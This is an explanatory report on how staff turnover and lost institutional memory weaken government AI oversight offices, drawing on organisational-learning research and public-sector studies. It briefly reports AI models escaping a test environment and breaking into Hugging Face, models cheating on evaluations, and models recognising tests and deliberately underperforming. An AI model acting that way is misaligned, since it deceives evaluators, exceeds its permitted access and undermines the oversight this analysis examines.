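# Staff turnover and institutional memory in government oversight of AI

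## What must a government know to oversee AI, and who holds that knowledge?

Governments oversee advanced AI by testing AI models, studying the harm they could do and, where the law allows, ordering the companies that build them to change their practices. Small specialist offices do most of this work. They depend on staff who understand how AI models behave, many of whom could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. What an office can do therefore depends partly on who has left and how much of their knowledge the office has kept.

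### Testing institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel companies. A regulator can demand documents, order a company to act and punish a refusal. A comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) shows this difference in the United States. The federal car safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, whereas federal testing of AI models depends on what companies have volunteered to do.

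Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside a government department. It tests leading AI systems before and after release, briefs British and allied policymakers on the risks, and researches safeguards. Companies give its staff early access to models and insight into how those models are developed.

The American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, assesses foreign models, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could endanger national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

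The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. It also develops tools for evaluating these models, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

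A regulator that can demand documents needs to retain different knowledge from an institute that can't. If the European Commission loses its papers on a model, Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require the company to send them again. An institute without that power has to ask, and the reply may depend on whether anyone at the company still knows and trusts anyone at the institute. But even officials who can demand documents have to know that there is something to ask about and which documents to request. In July 2026, weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an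 article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What the work requires

The most technical part is knowing how to build and read a model evaluation, a set of tasks that testers give a model under controlled conditions to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Much of the work of building one is preserved in software and documents. AISI has released many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, as open-source code, so a newcomer can rerun a test that a departed colleague wrote. NIST has published guidance on the statistics of evaluation results and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.

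Interpreting the result is harder to hand over. A model may score zero on a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because its safeguards made it refuse, because a tool in the test crashed, or because it recognised the test and held back. A high score can also mislead, since models sometimes cheat, as a CAISSI research note discusses. Telling these cases apart takes technical judgment, the ability to decide what a test result or a company's claim shows when no rule settles it. This judgment relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to write down in full. In *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, Stark (2024) similarly describes the craft of public administration as something people learn on the job, by watching others and through their own experience.

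An office also needs to know what a given company has promised and how it has behaved. The promises are mostly in documents. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing models before release, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new directives. The signed text remains when staff leave, but knowledge of what each side understood by a loosely worded clause may be lost. Renegotiation makes this worse, because only the people who remember the old agreement can tell what the new one gave up. Records of conduct are even less complete. If a company delivered its model a week late, or answered a slightly different question from the one it was asked, that is recorded at best in a staff member's email.

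A government also needs to know the reasons for its past decisions. Suppose an institute runs every dangerous-chemistry test ten times because an early model gave harmless answers nine times and a harmful one on the tenth. Any new employee can follow the routine, but only the two people who were there may know the reason for it. When money runs short, someone who doesn't know the reason will sensibly cut the ten runs to three.

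Last, officials must know whom to call. An evaluator who sees a worrying answer about a pathogen quickly needs a biologist with the right security clearance. A contact list is less useful than knowing the people on it. Standing meetings help preserve some of this knowledge when staff leave, because a newcomer who takes over a seat is introduced to the other members. The US taskforce on AI testing for national security, for example, had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

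### How people leave

Turnover is the share of staff who leave an office in a year, whether for another government post or for an outside job. The vacancy rate is the share of its posts that are unfilled at a given time. An office with 50 posts and 40 staff has a vacancy rate of 20%, and if ten of the 40 leave during the year, its turnover is 25%. The two rates can change independently. An office that replaces everyone who leaves within a day has almost no vacancies, but it may still have lost most of its institutional knowledge. An office under a hiring freeze may have many unfilled posts and no turnover, in which case it is short-staffed but has not lost institutional knowledge.

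Some staff movement is deliberate, such as rotation, in which officials move between posts or supervised companies on a schedule. A secondment is a temporary posting of someone who keeps a job with another employer. For example, an AI company's engineer might spend a year at an institute and then go back. The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees, in either direction. A cooling-off period is a time after leaving office during which the law or the employer bars certain jobs or contacts.

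When an official transfers to another ministry, the government as a whole loses less than when one resigns, though the immediate effect on the office is much the same. The transferred official can still answer a former colleague's questions and brings some knowledge of AI to a ministry that may have had none. Stark counts this spread of knowledge as one of the benefits of moving staff around.

### Institutional memory and institutional amnesia

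Institutional memory is what an organisation can still recall and use after the people who learned it have left. Research on it usually starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* counted more than 300 later articles that cite it. Walsh and Ungson distinguished several "retention bins" where organisations store their past. Individuals hold recollections, and culture holds shared ways of seeing problems, such as how sceptical testers are of a company's own figures. "Transformations" are the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, which at a testing institute would include the steps from receiving a model to signing a report. Structures are roles and the expectations attached to them. "Ecology" is the physical workplace, where a junior evaluator who sits beside a senior one overhears things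 that are not in any manual.

On this account, when someone leaves, the organization loses one store of knowledge and keeps the others. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, was less reassuring in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000). He defined institutional amnesia as a decline in public bodies' ability and willingness to reach and use relevant past experience. He listed four ways it happens: officials never make a record, they lose it, they can't get at it quickly, or they could but don't think to look. Better filing helps with the first three but not the last.

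Pollitt blamed the loss of institutional memory on constant reorganisation, moves from paper to electronic files and between kinds of software, the decline of the lifelong public career, and a management fashion for treating the past as irrelevant. Two of his cases come close to AI oversight. At OFTEL, then the UK's telecoms regulator, staff turnover was so high and record keeping so poor that outside consultants were sometimes the best substitute for a memory. At the European Commission, a senior official told him that there were plenty of archived evaluations, but that staff had no time to read them and, after enough changes of personnel, some did not know they existed. Ambitious Commission officials changed posts about every three years, and a reputation for deep expertise in one subject could hold back a career as easily as help it. These are vignettes from the 1990s, and Pollitt conceded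 that nobody had done the research to establish how widespread the problem was.

The US centre illustrates his point about reorganisation. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, presented the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes all three names. Some notices shorten the first to "AISI", which is also the British institute's abbreviation, so a new employee who searches old papers for it will find two organisations. The publications themselves have survived, and a change of name does an office little harm if the people who can explain the old papers stay.

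*Institutional amnesia and public policy*, a later and broader study by Stark and Head, drew on interviews with 100 senior policy practitioners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, particularly emphasises the loss of the "why", which leaves officials doing things without knowing the story behind them. According to a summary by ANZSOG, a school for public managers in Australia and New Zealand, the officials he interviewed repeatedly mentioned the importance of storytellers, people who can recount each crisis and what the inquiry afterwards recommended. Stark also thinks some forgetting is useful, because a successor who does not know how things have always been done may do them better.

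If the reasons for a policy survive as a story, it matters how many people can tell it. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) draws on 40 interviews about four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It found that people combined documents with their own recollections into shared accounts, many of which sat outside the responsible ministry, and it argues that the older literature was wrong to picture memory as a single file in a single department. When the British government dropped its zero-carbon homes policy in 2015, the body that had worked out the technical detail closed, but its former director set up a new company with the same operational and technical directors and continued much of the work. In New Zealand, five justice agencies wrote nearly everything down, but a manager still thought their way of working would outlive individuals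 only "so long as everybody doesn't change at once".

The interviews are good evidence of where institutional memory is held, but they were not designed to measure whether offices with shared memories make better decisions. One of the four cases also shows a risk of relying on others' knowledge. When the Australian state of Victoria made smart electricity meters compulsory, the government relied on the utilities for expertise it lacked, and a consumer advocate told the researchers that "the industry has all the expertise. The government doesn't. The regulator doesn't." Spreading memory across many organisations is reassuring when the others are neutral, but in AI the people outside government who know a model best work for the company being tested. Another government's institute is a safer place to keep a second copy of that knowledge, and the British and American institutes have run joint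 tests of unreleased models.

Researchers from both camps, including all four who wrote the earlier interview study, have since collaborated on a book, *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that Westminster-style bureaucracies do suffer from amnesia, and that the loss affects relationships and shared meanings as well as records.

### When an evaluator leaves

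An evaluator at an AI safety institute might test three generations of one company's models over two years and then resign. The successor would inherit well-organized files containing the agreement with the company, three reports, the test code, the scores and a log of every answer the models gave. With these, the successor could run the same tests on the fourth model and plot the trend in scores across all four.

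The line may mislead. In the first round, the model did badly at hacking tasks until the evaluator read the logs, noticed that a time limit was cutting it off, and doubled the limit. The code contains the new limit but not the reason for it. In the second round, the company mistakenly supplied a version with different safeguards from the one it later released. They settled the mix-up by telephone, and from then on the evaluator began every round by asking exactly which version had arrived, though no checklist includes that question.

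The most serious loss comes from the third round. Scores barely rose, and the evaluator suspected that the model could tell it was being tested, because its answers were cautious in a way that the two earlier models' answers were not. The report gives the scores but omits the suspicion, which was not enough to publish. Thousands of pages of logs still exist, but only someone who had read all three sets would know what to compare. This is Pollitt's last kind of forgetting, in which the record is complete and accessible but nobody has a reason to open it.

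The suspicion might have been wrong, and a successor without it might look at the fourth model more fairly. But a colleague who had sat in on the third round could have passed it on as a doubt to check. Without such a colleague, the successor starts the fourth round by asking the company how the earlier tests went, and can't independently check the answer.

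## How do departures reduce what an office can do?

The successor in that example took over at once. More often, a specialist's post stands empty for months, and whoever fills it needs months more to become useful. An office can easily calculate how much work it loses this way, but the loss of knowledge is harder to estimate.

### Empty posts and new recruits

The number of empty posts equals the number of departures a year multiplied by the time it takes to fill a post, in years. If 20 people leave each year and each post stays empty for half a year, about ten posts are empty at any time.

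Suppose an office has 100 posts, a quarter of its serving staff leave each year, and filling a post takes six months. If the office has S staff, S/4 leave each year, and S/8 posts are empty at any time because each stays empty for half a year. Staff and empty posts add up to 100, so S × 1.125 = 100 and S is about 89. The office has about 11 empty posts, and it loses and hires about 22 people a year.

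Those 22 recruits are not yet worth 22 experienced staff. If each does half as much in the first year as an experienced colleague, the office loses the work of another 11 people, and its 100 posts produce what 78 experienced staff would. Each departure has cost a full year of one experienced person's work, half of it while the post was empty and half while the recruit was learning. In general:

output = posts × (1 − turnover × years of work lost per recruit) ÷ (1 + turnover × years to fill a post)

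Training recruits also takes up their colleagues' time. If each recruit needs a tenth of an experienced person's year, or about five weeks, output falls from 78 to 76. In a small technical office, the trainer is likely to be the senior evaluator whose time is already the scarcest.

The output figure does not measure staff members' length of service. If a quarter leave each year, 75% of any intake remains after one year, 56% after two and 42% after three (0.75 cubed). Once the office has run like this for some time, the same percentages of its whole staff will have served at least one, two and three years. Only about 50 of the 100 posts are then held by someone with at least two years' service, the time the evaluator in the earlier example needed to see three generations of one company's models.

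The fewer people who knew why an office made a decision, the more likely the reason is to be lost when staff leave. If only one person knew, there is a 58% chance that they have left after three years. The chance that everyone who knew has left falls to about 33% with two people and 11% with four. These figures assume that people leave independently of each other. The risk is higher when a team leaves with its leader.

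The table changes one input at a time and leaves out training by colleagues.

| Change to the example | Staff in post | Output, in experienced staff | Share of an intake left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 78 | 42% |
| Turnover of 12.5% | 94 | 88 | 67% |
| Turnover of 50% | 80 | 60 | 13% |
| Three months to fill a post | 94 | 82 | 42% |
| A year to fill a post | 80 | 70 | 42% |
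| Recruits do three-quarters of the work in their first year | 89 | 83 | 42% |
| Recruits do no useful work in their first year | 89 | 67 | 42% |

Of the three inputs, turnover matters most, because it determines both how many posts are empty and how many people are learning. Halving it raises output exactly as much as halving both the time to fill a post and the work lost per recruit. It is also the only input that changes the share of an intake that remains. Filling every post the same day would raise output to about 88 but leave that share at 42%. Halving turnover may be much harder than halving hiring time, though, since the office may have little control over what AI companies offer its staff.

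The example assumes that newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave, and that those who leave do so on the anniversary of their arrival. If departures were instead spread evenly through the year, output would be about 79, and 47% of an intake would remain after three years. The example also assumes that hiring continues. Under a hiring freeze, the office would shrink from 100 people to 75 after one year and 42 after three.

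A more serious problem is that the sum treats people as interchangeable. If an office's only chemist with the right security clearance leaves, chemical-weapons testing may stop for six months, even though the output figure drops by only one. Conversely, some people who leave were not doing much. Only field studies can show how large the loss is.

### How fast experience decays

Economists have tried to measure the loss of knowledge itself, mostly in factories. A factory's costs usually fall as it gains experience, and if experience lasted for ever, costs today would depend on everything the factory had ever made. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), who studied American wartime shipyards, let older experience count for less. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, give the usual formula:

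E(t) = λ × E(t−1) + q(t)

Here E is the stock of useful experience, q is the experience gained in the latest period, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that is still useful. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. Suppose a testing office completes ten evaluations a quarter and λ is 0.7. Its stock levels off at about 33 evaluations' worth of experience, when the office forgets as much each quarter as it gains. If λ is 0.9, the stock levels off at 100. A modest change in the rate of forgetting can therefore matter more than a large increase in testing.

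Estimates of λ vary widely. Benkard (2000) found that an aircraft maker kept 61% of its experience over a year, while Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found that pizza franchises kept only 47% over a month. The shipyard result, which started this line of research, may not hold. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from records in the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. With these fuller records, Thompson could account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard slows down when it switches to an unfamiliar ship, and in cruder data that slowdown looks like forgetting.

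Strikes offer another check, since production stops and workers get out of practice. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes at the plants making two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011 (the aircraft in Benkard's study). Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. The economists gave as one reason that supervisors and managers had kept working on the production line. These strikes show that a factory can survive an interruption when the people who understand the work are still there. Strikers return to their jobs, though, so the finding offers little reassurance about an office whose specialists have resigned.

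Most of these studies can't separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of people staying and getting rusty. David and Brachet could do so because ambulance records in Mississippi name the paramedic on every run. They analysed about 140,000 runs to injured patients between 2001 and 2005, with work histories going back to 1991, and measured performance by the time from the start of a call to the patient's arrival in hospital. An ambulance company carried 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, so about 24% survived a full year. The quarterly figure was 77% for paramedics who stayed, while 37% of the experience of those who had left still counted. On these estimates, departures did nearly twice as much damage as fading skills and accounted for about 62% of all forgetting when a novice replaced the average paramedic.

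This is the best evidence of its kind, but the effect of experience in it is small. A paramedic with 50% more experience completed an average 36-minute run only about 40 seconds faster, so the companies were quickly losing experience that made little difference to their speed. The evidence doesn't show whether experience matters more in judging an AI model, but that seems likely, since an evaluator has no protocol for deciding whether a model is holding back. David and Brachet also note that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. If so, evaluators who stay should keep their judgment fairly well, and departures should account for an even larger share of the expertise their office loses.

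The study also gives reason to be cautious about judging an AI office by its turnover rate. Two ambulance companies of the same size that each lose one paramedic have the same rate, even if one lost a veteran and the other a beginner. When David and Brachet compared companies within the same contract areas, hiring and departure rates barely predicted performance. The amount of experience lost with the leavers predicted it much better.

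Since 37% of the leavers' experience still counted, some of it seems to have stayed behind. The organisation theorists Levitt and March (1988) argue that routines can survive considerable turnover because they do not depend on who carries them out. A routine preserves the lesson of past experience but not the history behind it, which is roughly the loss of the "why" that Stark describes.

### When some turnover helps

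An office that remembers too well can suffer when the world changes. The standard argument comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), which uses a small computer simulation to show how exploitation and exploration compete. Exploitation means making good use of what an organisation already knows, and exploration means trying things that may turn out better or worse.

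Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each of which is either +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organisation also has a "code", its stock of official beliefs and procedures, which starts out entirely blank. Four probabilities then drive what happens in each round:

- p1, the rate of socialisation: where a person's belief differs from the code, the chance that the person adopts the code's version.
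- p2, the rate at which the code improves: how readily it shifts towards the majority view among people who are right about more facts than the code is.
- p3, turnover: the chance that a person leaves and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place.
- p4, turbulence: the chance that a fact reverses.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality. People learn only from the code, and the code improves only by incorporating the beliefs of people who happen to know better. With no turnover and no turbulence, everyone eventually agrees with the code, including its errors, and improvement stops. Fast socialisation makes this happen too soon, because newcomers who would have been right about something give up their view before it can reach the code. The organisation therefore ends up with more knowledge when people are slow to conform.

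Turnover always greatly reduces what the average person knows. Its effect on the code depends on how fast people conform to it (p1). When they conform slowly (p1 of 0.1), turnover makes the code worse, because people leave before they have absorbed much. When they conform fast (p1 of 0.9), moderate turnover makes it better. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know overlaps less with the code, and one of them is occasionally right where the code is wrong.

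In March's simulation of a changing world, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each round, so a little more than one fact reversed every two rounds on average. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to notice that the facts had changed. With 10% turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely.

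This does not justify letting AI specialists go. A round in the simulation has no fixed length, so 10% per round can't be converted into an annual rate. Departures in the simulation are also random, whereas an AI company will try to hire the evaluators it finds most impressive. The code improves by learning from those people, so an office that loses them first benefits less from turnover and is harmed more by it. March also points out that turnover brings in much less that is new if the organisation picks newcomers who already think as it does.

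*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) relaxes some of March's assumptions by letting people experiment with random changes to their beliefs. A good deal of free experimentation helped the organisation learn, while turnover helped only at low levels. Staff at an AI testing institute can do more than change their beliefs at random, because they can run an experiment and see the result. This gives the institute a source of new ideas that March's organisation lacked, so it should need fewer departures to stay up to date.

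March's simulation also leaves out tacit knowledge, because any belief can pass into the code. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, added it and let people learn directly from each other. A departure can then remove knowledge the code never contained. Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, found that when people forget, slower learning is no longer always better, and faster learning between colleagues often helps. That weakens March's case for slow socialisation, at least for an office that forgets quickly. An evaluator who is likely to leave within four years should probably teach colleagues from the start.

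### Why an official would bother to learn

Much of what officials learn at work takes effort, and an official who doubts that the effort will be worthwhile may not make it. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a formal model of this choice.

The model has two periods and two players, a legislature and an official. The legislature first decides how much discretion to grant, meaning how far the official may move policy in either direction from a neutral policy of zero. The official then decides whether to take on the burden of becoming an expert. The outcome equals the chosen policy plus a random disturbance, and only an expert sees the disturbance before choosing and can correct for it. At the end of the first period, the official may leave for an outside job. An official who wants to stay keeps the post only with some probability, which represents job security. The legislature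 can give more discretion in the second period to an official who became an expert in the first.

In the model, officials are either "zealots", who care about what policy achieves, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature can't tell them apart. It would most like expert slackers, who would carry out its wishes without an agenda of their own, but the model never produces them. In one kind of stable result, nobody acquires expertise or stays long. In the other, zealots become experts and stay for their careers, while slackers do neither.

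Officials need both job security and discretion to have reason to become experts. If they have no discretion, they have no reason to want expertise, even if they will be in the job long enough to use it. Officials who do have discretion may still do the work of learning and then lose the post. Suppose it takes 100 hours to master the record of a company's dealings with the office, and that doing so is worth 60 hours in each year the official remains. An official who is sure of two years gains 120 hours, so they make the effort. An official with only an even chance of a second year doesn't, because the expected gain is 90 hours, less than the time it takes to learn the record.

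The earlier arithmetic therefore understates the damage. An office loses knowledge when people leave, and the remaining staff also learn less if they expect to leave themselves. The US centre has had three names and has renegotiated its agreements with companies, so an official there could reasonably wonder how long the details of any particular arrangement will be worth knowing.

Gailmard and Patty's argument applies to expertise that loses at least some of its value when the official leaves government. Officials will learn skills that AI companies pay for, such as getting past a model's safeguards or building tests for AI agents, with or without job security. Knowing how one company answered the office's last five requests is worth much less elsewhere, and confidentiality rules may stop the official from using it. An office whose staff lack job security is therefore likely to have people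 who are up to date on the technology but know little about the office's past dealings.

The two political scientists stress that the model's remedy has a drawback. The experts who stay are the ones with strong views about policy, and discretion lets them act on those views. In an AI office, they might be people who took a large pay cut because they fear the technology or because they want to see it widely adopted. A government that wants their expertise has to accept some of their judgment too. This result depends on discretion being the only reward for expertise. An office that could pay more to people who had mastered its files might not need to give them as much discretion.

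### Which knowledge about AI lasts

March's argument for turnover is strongest where facts change quickly, and Gailmard and Patty's argument for secure careers is strongest where knowledge has little value outside the office. An AI office needs both kinds of knowledge, so the effect of a departure depends on which kind the office loses.

| Knowledge | What makes it out of date | Where a replacement could come from |
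|---|---|---|
| Ways round one model's safeguards | The company changes the model | Almost any skilled recruit |
| What counts as a high score on a test | The next generation of models | Recent results |
| Evaluation design | New kinds of model behaviour, over years | An experienced evaluator, in part |
| How a company has behaved | A change in the company's leadership or practice | Files, and people who were there |
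| Legal precedent | New law or court rulings | Files, and lawyers who worked on the case |

Legal precedent includes a regulator's past decisions as well as court judgments. If the EU AI Office once accepted a sparse response to a request for documents, another company's lawyers will cite that decision, and the officials dealing with them need to know why the Office made it.

Under the decay formula, turnover affects the two kinds of knowledge differently. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge of particular models loses three-quarters of its value each year, even in the head of someone who stays, and that knowledge of evaluation design loses a tenth. After three years, a person who stayed would retain less than 2% of the knowledge about particular models and 73% of the knowledge about design. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and take all their knowledge with them, the office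 retains under 1% of the first and 31% of the second. Departures have made almost no difference to what the office knows about old models, because that knowledge would have become outdated anyway, but it has lost more than half of what it would have known about designing tests. David and Brachet make the same point about industry in general, that when technology changes, experience loses value and losing experienced workers hurts less.

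High turnover therefore does less damage in a team that looks for new ways round safeguards than in one that deals with companies or decides what counts as compliance. Recruits may even help the first team more than March's simulation implies, because March's newcomers knew nothing on average, whereas an engineer from an AI company may know more about current models than anyone in the office. But no recruit arrives knowing what the office and a company agreed by telephone two years ago. A growing office can also gain fresh technical knowledge from new hires without anyone having to leave.

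The boundary between the two kinds can move, and long-serving staff may be the last to notice. An evaluator who started out testing early models might have learned to treat a score of zero as proof that a model lacked a skill. That rule was sensible until models began to recognise tests and deliberately underperform. March's argument suggests that a recruit without the habit may question the zero sooner.

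## Do turnover, transfers and vacancies make public bodies perform worse?

When someone leaves, an office loses what they knew, but their replacement may question habits that veterans have stopped noticing. Only evidence from public bodies can show which effect is usually larger. Offices with high turnover tend to perform worse, but people also leave offices that are already badly run, so the poor performance may have come first. The most useful studies therefore examine staff changes unrelated to how well an office was working.

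### Brazilian schools after close elections

Brazil's municipalities run most of the country's primary schools, and a new mayor can replace many of their staff. Politicians appoint about 60% of the headmasters, and about a third of the teachers are on contracts without job security. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the change of party.

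A year after the election, pupils in towns with a new ruling party scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in tests. That drop would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 47th or 48th. Although the drop is small for one child, it is sizeable for a school system. In their 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues estimate that it is about a third of the gain from some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes. In the same towns, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers.

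The three economists also checked whether a change of party hurt pupils in other ways. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control had no extra staff changes and no fall in scores, which rules out a general shock such as a rise in crime. Spending does not explain the result either, because education's share of the budget rose for a while after a change of party. Whether the winning party was to the left or the right also made no difference.

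The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, which explains part of the drop, but these differences were too small to account for all of it. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration. Breaking up a working team therefore seems to do harm in itself, beyond any difference in quality between those who leave and their replacements. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, later reran the analysis and reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

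This is the best evidence that staff changes can cause worse public services, but it covers only changes in which many people left at once and the politicians who chose their successors may have been rewarding supporters. The closest parallel in AI oversight is a new government that removes an office's leaders and staff. When an evaluator resigns for a better-paid job, the remaining colleagues can brief the successor, so each departure may do less harm.

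### Does a little turnover help?

In March's simulation, moderate turnover sometimes improved an organisation's knowledge. *Employee turnover and organizational performance* (Meier and Hicklin, 2008) tested a similar idea on school districts in Texas. Higher teacher turnover went with worse results on the districts' main goal, getting pupils through the state's standard test. On a harder secondary goal, preparing pupils for university, results were best at moderate turnover.

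AI offices' work looks more like the harder task, so moderate turnover could help them, but only if the recruits are better than the people they replace or the organisation had become stale. A school district that teachers want to work in can lose some each year and replace them with better ones, but an institute that struggles to match AI companies' pay may not be able to.

The shape of the curve also depends partly on how researchers look for it. The usual method, as described in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, is to fit this equation:

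performance = a₁ × turnover + a₂ × turnover² + other factors

If a₁ is positive and a₂ is negative, performance rises with turnover and then falls, and the best rate is −a₁ ÷ (2 × a₂). For example, if a₁ is 0.4 and a₂ is −2, the best rate is 10%, and at 20% performance is back to its level with no turnover. The equation makes the curve symmetric, so performance always falls after the peak as steeply as it rose. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* argues for a more flexible method that estimates the costs and benefits of turnover separately.

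Knowing the best turnover rate would not help a small office much anyway. In an office of 20 people, a target of 10% means losing two people a year, and which two leave matters more than the rate, as with the Mississippi paramedics.

The effect of turnover also depends on why people leave. *Employee Voluntary and Involuntary Turnover and Organizational Performance* separates resignations from dismissals, using four years of data from Florida school districts. Its hypothesis is that resignations do steady harm, whereas a few dismissals help and many hurt. As predicted, performance in the districts first rose with dismissals and then fell. An overall turnover rate can hide this pattern. Most of the worry about AI offices concerns people who resign because a company wants them, the kind of departure least likely to help an office.

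Reviews of the wider research, much of it about private firms, also link higher turnover to worse performance. Park and Shaw (2013), in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, pooled earlier studies and found that organisations with higher turnover performed somewhat worse on average. The link was clear for resignations and mass layoffs, but close to zero for individual dismissals. Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht (2013), in *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover*, also found a negative link, which was stronger for measures close to the work itself than for more distant ones such as financial results. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, which combined 157 estimates from 48 samples, describes earlier findings as mostly negative but complicated, and tests six conditions that might explain why they differ.

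Pooling studies makes these averages more precise, but it can't separate cause from effect if the original studies didn't. The averages are useful here mainly because they show that the Texas and Florida patterns also occur outside schools.

### When governments move officials around

The effect of a transfer depends heavily on why the government makes it. Politicians in India can't easily dismiss senior civil servants, but they can move them. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) followed the careers of these officials and found that politicians controlled them through frequent transfers between posts of differing importance. Transfers became more common when a state got a new chief minister. Highly skilled officials faced fewer political transfers, but belonging to the same caste as the ruling party's core voters also helped a career. If loyalty or background can secure a good post,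 an official has less reason to spend years mastering a subject. Gailmard and Patty described the same problem, but with the threat of dismissal rather than transfer.

Transfers can also reward good work. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with property tax inspectors in Pakistan. The tax department ranked inspectors in the experimental groups by performance and let them choose their next posts in that order. Tax revenue grew faster in those groups than among inspectors under the ordinary system, so the benefit of offering better posts evidently outweighed the harm from moving inspectors.

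An AI institute would find this hard to copy. Tax revenue is easy to count, and an inspector who moves to another neighbourhood still does much the same job. If the institute ranked evaluators by how many tests they finished, they would finish more tests and spend less time reading the logs. If it ranked them by how many dangerous capabilities they reported, they would have a reason to report doubtful ones.

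Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used the movement of managers between Italian social security offices to measure how much difference a manager makes. Some managers raised productivity wherever they went. Much of the gain came from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over, so some departures accompanied an improvement. However, these offices processed claims, which remaining staff can take over more easily than the testing of an AI model that only a departed colleague knew well.

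This is evidence for appointing good managers, but it doesn't show that moving them is harmless, because Fenizia studied only managers who moved between offices and did not compare rotating managers with keeping them in place. None of the three studies establishes whether an inspector becomes sharper or more lenient after years with one company.

### Vacant leadership posts and acting heads

At least 30% of the leadership jobs in US Cabinet departments that require Senate confirmation lack a confirmed appointee at any given time, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). An acting official usually does the job in the meantime. The law generally limits acting officials to 210 days, although a change of president or a pending nomination extends the limit.

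Turnover and vacancies can vary independently among leaders, as they can among other staff. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, give two examples from the first Trump administration. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four confirmed or acting secretaries in four years but went only about four months without a confirmed one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had the same leader throughout, who was never confirmed. Across the agencies in the study, the number of leadership changes had almost no correlation with the length of vacancies.

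To see whether vacancies go with poor performance, the two political scientists surveyed senior federal officials in 2020 and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well their own agencies carried out their missions. They approached 16,232 people and received 1,485 complete responses, enough to rate 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation. They then counted how long each agency had been without a confirmed head since January 2017. The average was 17 months, or about 40% of the time.

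After adjustment for other differences between agencies, those whose top post had been vacant for three to four years were rated about one standard deviation lower on performance than those with a confirmed head throughout, or about half a point on the survey's scale. This estimate compares the extremes. The simple correlation between performance and the length of vacancies was only −0.17, so vacancies alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

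Piper and Lewis also tried to check whether poor performance came before the vacancies. Agencies with less skilled workforces in 2014 were not clearly more likely to have long vacancies later, although the estimate was in that direction. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show how an agency changed after its leader left. It also relied on officials to judge their own agencies.

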